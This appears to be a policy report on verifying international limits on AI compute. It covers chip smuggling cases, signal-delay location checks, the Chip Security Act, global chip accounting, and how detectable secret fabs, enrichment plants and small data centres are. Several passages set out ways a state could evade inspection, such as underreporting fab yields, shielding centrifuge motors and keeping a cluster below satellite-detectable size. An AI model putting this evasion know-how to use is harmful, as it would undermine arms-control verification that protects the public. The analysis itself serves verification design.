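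The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors have charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through an intermediary company. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. These are allegations, and the only servers that the indictment explicitly says reached China are $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The indictment also says the intermediary could not have stored or used as many servers as it was buying.

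If the prosecutors are right, the sales records named a real buyer that received the servers, but were misleading about what happened next. Comparing the buyer's purchases with what was on its premises could have exposed this, even if the documents might have been consistent with one another. In a smaller case, the company Hao Global reached a plea deal over 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. That many chips could train the 70-billion-weight model described earlier in three to four months.

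Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is one case where someone compared the chips bought with the chips on site. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, should be zero, but it does not prove smuggling, since some of the chips might be in storage or at other sites.

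Customs records can be compared between countries in a similar way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap supports the other evidence but would be weak on its own.

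C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for named products and identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. The search could find only chips that the available documents mentioned explicitly.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that smugglers cannot get Nvidia's support or repairs, and that data centres built on diverted chips will fail (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). Refusing repairs may make smuggled chips less valuable, but it does not seem to have deterred buyers much, since they have apparently kept buying hundreds of thousands of them.

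### Measuring location by signal delay

A more secure method would have the chip identify itself. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its private key to compute a signature for that number, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The random number is new each time, so the owner cannot replay an old signature.

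The time the reply takes also limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and receives the signed reply five milliseconds later, the signal has covered at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 km away. That range includes the data centres of southern Malaysia but no part of mainland China. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

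All this depends on the key staying in the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting it the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, points to demonstrations of delay checks on H100s. These show that the timing works on existing chips, but they provide little evidence about whether the key would survive a government laboratory's attempts to extract it.

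Delay checks are also imprecise. They can distinguish Malaysia from China, but may not distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, or a declared data centre from an undeclared one a few streets away. Scher and Thiergart consider this an advantage, since owners may accept a check that reveals only a general location. Export officials mostly need to know which country the chips are in, but inspectors under an international agreement would need to know which building, and would have to visit it.

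A missing reply is hard to interpret, because the chip may be smuggled, broken, disconnected or switched off. If 1% of 20 million chips were offline for ordinary reasons at any given time, inspectors would have to explain 200,000 missing replies.

### What US law requires

No US law yet requires location checks on exported AI chips. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences to sell chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than the central estimate of the number smuggled through 2025.

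The main proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. By July 2026 it was one of three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the final text was still unpublished on 4 December.

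Earlier versions of the Chip Security Act differ on what it would require. An August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip could leave the country. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser because periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count as a security mechanism, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

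Under the current draft, the mechanism could be inspections, company attestations or replies to location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These differ greatly in strength. An attestation is another document and could fail in the same way as the existing ones. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the quoted wording supports the objection.

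The bill would not let the government switch chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, Newsroom America reported. Foster's account has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. In December 2025, however, Nvidia announced that it had technology able to fulfil some of the requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry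 support*. Nvidia's product is monitoring software that estimates location partly from signal delay. Installing it is optional, so an owner with something to hide can decline.

Congress is also considering rewards for informants. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026. Its co-sponsor, Mike Rounds, said the act would pay whistleblowers for credible information about smuggling (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

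Even a strict version of the Chip Security Act would cover only part of what an international agreement needs, because it applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chinese inspectors would presumably want to verify the American chips too.

### A material balance for the world's chips

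Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's stock of AI chips outsiders can account for. Their figures can be set out like a nuclear plant's accounts of its nuclear material.

| Entry | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 |
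| Inside data centres that Epoch AI had located, whoever owns them | about 3.0 (15%) |

Koopmanschap and Barten's total is in H100-equivalents, though they call the units chips. The underlying database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, converts each chip model to this unit by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives the same total, about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

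The distinction between chips and H100-equivalents matters because inspectors count chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 each. Google's recent chips each count as about 2.5. A shortfall of a million H100-equivalents could therefore be more than three million A100s or 400,000 of Google's recent chips, so a registry would need a separate balance for each model.

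The table also lacks the most important entry in a nuclear account, a physical count at the end of the period. Epoch AI instead infers the total from company revenues, analysts' estimates and press reports. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges that mostly span a factor of about two, and it does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. Fixing the mistake removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, from the estimate.

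Most of the 3.36 million with other owners are probably not hidden. The category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that closer research would leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips may not show up as missing. Somebody first bought them legally, so they are part of the total and may appear under the intermediary's name. The 1.12 million counted for China excludes them.

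Outsiders have since located many more chips, and the world total has also grown. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list of data centres covered 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. If they all hold about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the average for the five largest, together they have some 17 million. The world total would then be about 37 million, or between 22 and 57 million given the range for the share covered.

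An error of 1% in the older total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the training speed assumed earlier, that many chips can do 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ in a year. They could train the 70-billion-weight model in less than a day. The proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list start at totals between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The missing chips would reach the lower limit in three and a half hours and the upper one in about five months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could be up to twice as fast.

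Much smaller numbers of chips may also matter. At the December hearing, senators discussed a CNBC report, summarised by Gioino, that a Chinese satellite company had used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that identifies aircraft and ships in satellite images. The A800 calculates about as fast as the A100, so the 16 chips amount to roughly five H100-equivalents, too few for any global balance to reveal their loss. It is unclear whether the company bought them before export controls covered the A800.

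A registry that recorded chips at the fab could count new ones exactly if it covered every fab, leaving the existing stock as the main uncertainty. The compute sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the world's total compute kept growing at that rate, chips made before the registry began would make up 40% of it after one year and 6% after three, ignoring retirements. But an agreement that limited production would slow this decline, and a hidden stock could still do as much computing as before, however small its share became.

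## Hiding a chip factory compared with hiding an enrichment plant

A state that wanted unregistered chips could try to build a chip factory in secret, as Iran did with enrichment plants. Enrichment plants are far easier to hide. One that makes a bomb's worth of uranium a year fits in a large room, while an advanced chip factory has more than a hundred times the floor area. But chip factories are that large mainly for commercial reasons, and a state that wanted only enough chips to break an agreement could build a smaller one.

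### Why a centrifuge plant is small and quiet

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins at very high speed in a vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, which is a gas at low pressure. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation up and down the tube strengthens the effect, and scoops near the two ends draw off an enriched stream and a depleted one. Engineers connect centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Even an early design reaches weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages.

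Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, at around a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. If a pipe cracks, air leaks in and hardly any uranium leaks out. The rotors meet little friction, so the motors need little electricity. An older method, gaseous diffusion, used hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push the gas through porous barriers. Diffusion plants drew about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, while a typical centrifuge plant draws about 160, similar to what a restaurant uses.

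*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argued that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp on how much enrichment plants have shrunk. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost only $20 million.

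Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, describes a similar plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design, each doing five separative work units a year. The plant would make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium annually and need about 500 square metres of space and 200 kilowatts of power.

Habib also calculated whether the magnetic field of the motors could be detected from outside. A sensor might pick up 1,000 unshielded centrifuges from one or two kilometres away. An aluminium casing one centimetre thick around each motor would reduce the range to about 100 metres, and a five-centimetre casing would reduce it to less than 10. The method could help confirm a suspicion about one building, but it would be hopeless for searching a country.

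Inspectors could also look for the plants that supply the gas. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, proposed sampling the air for particles that form when uranium hexafluoride escapes from a conversion plant, which makes it from uranium ore concentrate. But according to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), nobody had yet deployed a robust system of environmental detection, partly because of its cost and partly because simple countermeasures could defeat it.

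A hidden plant can be smaller still if it starts with already enriched uranium. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment takes about 60 separative work units from 60% material if the waste is still enriched to 20%, compared with 5,400 from natural uranium. This makes Iran's missing stockpile more worrying. Iran may also have spare centrifuges. Iran Watch, which tracks the country's weapons programmes, calculated that Iran would have over 1,300 unused advanced centrifuges if it made 10% more than it installed at declared sites between February 2021 and May 2025.

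Kemp may underestimate how hard it is to run a centrifuge programme. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said that his study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and that technology was no longer the barrier by the 1980s, although a state still had to be able to manage research and development. Iran obtained its first blueprints and parts in 1987, from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but did not begin testing a complete cascade of 164 machines until 2006. Political pressure caused some of that delay, but most of the nineteen years had passed before the programme became public.

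### How Natanz and Fordow became known

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building centrifuge plants there. Habib notes that satellites could show details of a known plant, but analysts first needed someone to tell them where to look. Once inspectors got in, they found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad.

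Iran built its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in a letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching the site. Iran apparently wrote the letter because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran said it had started construction in 2007, and it began enriching uranium there at the end of 2011.

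According to Iran Watch, Fordow was designed with about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres) for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) reported an American estimate that the centrifuges could produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, but calculated that one bomb would take two years at the performance Iran's centrifuges were then achieving. Fordow needed six times the floor area of Habib's plant, and Natanz was even larger. The discovery of these two sites is therefore weak evidence that intelligence agencies would find a plant of the minimum size.

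### From wafer to AI chip

A fab starts with wafers, polished discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds transistors and wiring on them layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, a kind of stencil. After a developer washes away the unwanted resist, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. Instruments check that each pattern lines up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Making an advanced processor takes more than a thousand steps and three or four months.

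Technicians then test the processors on the wafer, saw them apart and send the working ones to a packaging plant, where machines mount each processor next to stacks of memory on a finely wired base. The memory comes from a separate fab that uses many of the same kinds of machine, so a secret programme would also need a secret supply of memory or a way to buy it without attracting attention.

Lithography is the hardest step to improvise. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes how an EUV machine works. Lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a 200,000°C plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make. ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh 180 tonnes and cost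 around $250 million each.

Fabs can also make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can misalign the patterns, so the fab makes fewer chips and more of them fail. The best DUV machines print finer patterns by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer, as Potkin explains in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

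Chips have to be made in a clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Fans push the air through filters continuously, and heavy foundations keep vibration away from the machines. Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly in extremely pure water. TSMC's first fab in Arizona was expected to need around 18,000 cubic metres of water a day before recycling. Fabs also use hydrofluoric acid, toxic gases and specialised resists, many of which come from a few Japanese companies.

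Fabs also depend on their suppliers after delivery. ASML's engineers help customers maintain its machines, which need spare parts and regular adjustment. Western governments could restrict this service, and Potkin cites that risk as one reason Chinese chipmakers want a domestic alternative. A secret fab could not invite the engineers in, so its staff would have to learn to repair the machines and find the parts themselves.

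### The two plants side by side

TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan makes chips of the H100's generation and newer. It has eight sections, each with about 58,000 square metres of clean room, and TSMC put the total investment at over 1.86 trillion Taiwan dollars, or about $60 billion. Building abroad costs more, and TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three fabs in Arizona. It began construction there in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The fab column below gives approximate figures for one such section or fab.

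| | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 500 m² | 58,000 m² of clean room |
| Electric power | 0.2 megawatts | 100 megawatts or more |
| Special equipment | 1,000 centrifuges and the electronics that drive them | EUV machines and hundreds of others |
| Suppliers | The state's own workshops, in Kemp's view | One for EUV machines, a few for most others |
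| Staff | A few dozen | Thousands |
| Emissions | Traces of uranium, undetectable beyond a few kilometres | Heat, waste water and fluorinated gases |
| Time to build | About four years at Fordow | Two to four years, if the machines are for sale |
| Cost | $20 million (2014) | $20 billion or more |
| Output needed for one violation | 25 kg of uranium-235, about a year's production | 80 to 80,000 H100s, at most a few days' production |

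A fab's emissions would not identify it with certainty, because aluminium smelters give off some of the same fluorinated gases and fabs burn off most of theirs before venting the exhaust. A fab uses roughly ten times as much power per square metre as a typical centrifuge plant, which makes it warmer and harder to disguise as a warehouse. It could still pass for a chemical works or a fab that makes ordinary chips.

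The numbers in the last row depend on what an agreement forbids. At the training speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Exceeding the lowest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, within a year would therefore take 80 chips, and exceeding the highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 80,000. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of the H100's size. If half of them work, 80,000 chips require about 2,700 wafers. A fab that processes 25,000 wafers a month could process that many in just over three days.

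### How small a secret fab could be

The size of a centrifuge plant depends on how much uranium it has to produce. A fab needs at least one of nearly every kind of machine before it can make any chips, and commercial owners add more machines to spread the cost. A government that wanted only 2,700 wafers a year could build only the smallest complete production line.

Imec, a Belgian research centre where chip companies develop new manufacturing processes, gives a rough idea of the size. It has about 12,000 square metres of clean room, a fifth of one section of Fab 18. At Fab 18's power per square metre, a plant that size would draw about 20 megawatts. It would still have 24 times the floor area of Habib's centrifuge plant and use 100 times the power, but many ordinary factories are as large.

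Imec's work depends on machines and engineers from the companies that supply commercial fabs. A secret production line would need the same equipment, which its operators would have to buy through intermediaries, divert from a known fab or build themselves. Inspectors would probably do better to trace the machines than to search for the building, for the same reason that Kemp suggested looking for conversion plants.

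### What China kept secret about lithography

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the best available test of whether a state could keep such a project secret. Reuters revealed in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to produce one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its EUV technology did not yield commercial chips until 2019.

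The project was part of a six-year government effort that involved thousands of engineers, and Huawei coordinated companies and institutes across the country. Former ASML engineers in the laboratory worked under false names and carried identity cards in those names. Managers isolated Huawei's teams from one another, and staff in some of them slept on site during the week. The project got parts by taking apart older ASML machines and buying second-hand components, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity.

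The secret prototype became public because two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters. Earlier public clues included eight patents on EUV light sources that a former ASML specialist's team had filed within 18 months, and an institute's advertisement offering "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers. Outsiders could tell from these that China was working on EUV lithography, as everyone assumed, but not how far it had got. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known more.

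China's newer DUV machines became public in a similar way. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in July 2026 that an unnamed state-backed company had begun making them, and a source then gave Potkin the company's name. Aishengna, a Shanghai company founded in August 2023 with registered capital of $1 billion, had attracted little notice for almost three years. It had no website and had published nothing about its operations. Company and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a known lithography firm, but outsiders needed Aishengna's name to look up those records.

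Aishengna planned to build about five chipmaking machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines still rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from older ASML machines. If so, inspectors would have to track used equipment and spare parts as well as new deliveries.

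By October 2026 China was more open about its EUV work. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that development was under way (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts for ASML's. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) placed the prototype three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions were pointless.

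"Viable" here means good enough for commercial production, which is a higher standard than a secret programme would need to meet. If ASML's machines expose 200 wafers an hour with 500 watts, a 15-watt machine would expose six an hour at the same rate per watt. Running half the time, it would manage about 26,000 exposures a year, enough for some 1,750 wafers if each needs 15 EUV layers. At 30 working processors per wafer, that is about 50,000 chips of the H100's size. This assumes mirrors and alignment as good as ASML's, which China does not have, so such a machine probably could not make the chips at all today. But if China solves those problems, the weak light source alone will not stop a small secret fab from working.

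### Factories whose owner is uncertain

Outsiders can learn about a fab they can see, as the fabs linked to Huawei show. In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, warned that Huawei was assembling a secret network of fabs, and said it had acquired at least two plants and was building three more, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023).

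Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that US export controls should have made impossible. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains why the phone's processor alarmed Washington. Analysts who took the phone apart concluded that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process using only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They could examine the processor because Huawei sold the phone in shops. If a state put secretly made AI chips in a secret data centre, outside analysts would have no sample to examine.

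In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three large fabs at Guanlan in Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says construction had begun in 2022 and that the newspaper also relied on site visits and people close to the manufacturers. Two of the three fabs belonged to other companies on paper, but The Asia Business Daily's *FT* reported a widespread view that Huawei controlled them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* concluded that Huawei owned and ran fabs under other names, and estimated that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools. DIGITIMES cited sources who thought the plant the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei probably belonged to a memory maker instead.

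Outsiders located the Chinese chip plants and dated their construction, but they could not agree on who owned them or tell from satellite images which chips the plants would make. China had no duty to declare the plants and did not hide them from satellites, so the case does not show how well a determined attempt to hide one would work.

### Hiding chips inside a declared fab

A state with its own chip industry may not need a secret fab, because it could make extra chips in one that inspectors already visit and hide them by underreporting how many chips work. Suppose a fab makes only AI chips, on 300,000 wafers a year with 60 chips each, and half of the 18 million chips work. If the operator reports that 49% work, 180,000 working chips go unrecorded, more than twice the number needed to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year.

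The wafer count would still balance, since the operator has declared every wafer. The false entry is in the test results, and yields vary naturally by more than one percentage point as engineers adjust the process. Inspectors would have to watch the tests, keep the rejects under seal and retest a sample before anyone destroyed them. This is feasible because rejected processors are solid objects that inspectors can account for individually. But inspectors would have to be in the plant more or less permanently, as they are at Rokkasho, and fabs guard their yields as closely as any other commercial secret.

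### Older fabs and existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex, and expect this to remain true for some years. The evidence supports them for chips as good as Nvidia's. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, and the Chinese EUV prototype had made no chips. No other country without ASML's EUV systems appears to be closer to making such chips.

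The claim is weaker for older technology. Chinese chipmakers already own many DUV machines and are still buying more. Potkin reported that China provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If a secret line made processors a third as fast as the H100, and only a fifth of them worked, each wafer would provide the equivalent of four H100s. Matching 80,000 H100s would then take 20,000 wafers a year, or about 1,700 a month, which is a small fraction of what a commercial fab produces. The chips would need more electricity for the same work, so the data centre would have to be larger.

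Koopmanschap and Barten accept that fab controls weaken as the compute needed for a violation falls, because less capable fabs then become good enough. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a fab will remain larger and easier to detect than the data centre that uses its chips, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden fabs. They also suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

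That comparison is convincing for an isolated fab, like the enrichment plant at Fordow. It is less convincing in a country with dozens of legitimate fabs, where inspectors could find the building and still not know what it makes. Under an agreement that requires all AI data centres to be declared, finding an undeclared one would prove a violation, but if inspectors found another factory whose owners said it made car chips, they would still have to investigate whether that was true.

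A state planning to break an agreement soon would probably not build a fab. A fab would take years and cost billions, and the world already has tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a million have no traceable owner, more than twelve times the 80,000 needed for 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A government could stockpile chips before the agreement took effect, and because AI chips usually work for several years, it would not need replacements for some time. Inspectors monitoring every fab in the world might therefore find no violation.

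## The smallest data centre that can be found from outside

A state that has stockpiled AI chips has to run them somewhere, and a running chip is much easier to detect than one in a crate. Almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove, so a large data centre is conspicuous. With fewer chips, the cooling equipment and power supply look more like those of ordinary buildings, and below some size nothing visible from outside distinguishes the data centre from them.

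### What a working data centre gives off

An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Aaron Scher and colleagues. A server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Pilz and Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that computing hardware takes 70% to 90% of a data centre's electricity and cooling takes most of the rest. On those figures, 100,000 H100s need about 140 to 180 megawatts.

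Air or water carries the heat from the chips to equipment that is usually outside the building. A chiller works like a refrigerator and typically blows the heat into the air with fans, while a cooling tower evaporates water. Removing 10 megawatts of heat by evaporation takes about 360 cubic metres of water a day. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup diesel generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

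Construction is visible for longer. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof, and analysts can follow much of this in free satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The company reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that it had not finished the foundations.

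Deliveries shrink in proportion to the number of chips. A hundred thousand H100s arrive in 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes, while a thousand arrive in 125 servers weighing 16 tonnes. Data centres also need many other specialised parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that documents from the suppliers of these parts could help reveal a hidden site.

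### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these traces fade as a data centre gets smaller. They assumed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is slightly low for actual H100s but close to the average for the largest new sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar or uses similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of cooling towers or chillers | Other very large data centres, aluminium smelters, large cryptocurrency mines |
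| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, factories, hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. The building would give off 5,000 watts per square metre of floor, five times the strength of full sunlight and 30 times as much as a typical centrifuge plant. Cooling towers, the usual equipment for removing that much heat, are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they are mostly found on large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an array of cooling towers at a 2,000-square-metre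 building would look anomalous.

The argument is reasonable, but the percentages make it look stronger than it is. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3% of them is well over 100,000. Many of these presumably have only small rooftop units, and an analyst would have to judge by the size of the equipment. A data centre's equipment need not be enormous. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates that the seven towers can remove 210 megawatts of heat, or 30 megawatts each, so a single tower with a third of that capacity would be enough for 10 megawatts.

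Some large data centres have no obvious outdoor cooling. Epoch AI describes a standard Amazon design that can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without visible fans. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as developers pack more computing power into each building.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, manufacturers' standard designs no longer include cooling towers. They use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad, and one or two can handle a megawatt. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same machines. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but they account for 19% of the floor area, so seeing one is not unusual.

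A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container, which manufacturers sell with cooling built in. The heat leaves through a few outdoor units like those of a shop or small office. About 43% of American commercial buildings have air conditioning of this general type. Koopmanschap and Barten find no external feature that would identify the container as a data centre.

Aircraft can photograph much finer detail than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, photographs from a plane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had permission for 15. But aircraft, like satellites, can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

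The size of these traces depends on electricity, and each generation of chips does more with the same amount. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts in September 2026 and will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. Ten megawatts there would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, up from 8,400 in September 2026. If performance per watt kept improving by 1.6 times a year, a container that holds 100 H100-equivalents today would hold about 1,000 in five years.

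### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

The claim that satellites can find data centres above 10 megawatts rests largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that uses satellite images to identify data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

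Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all data centres under 10 megawatts would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also has nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Clymer's sample had no site of about that size, so his results neither support nor contradict their view.

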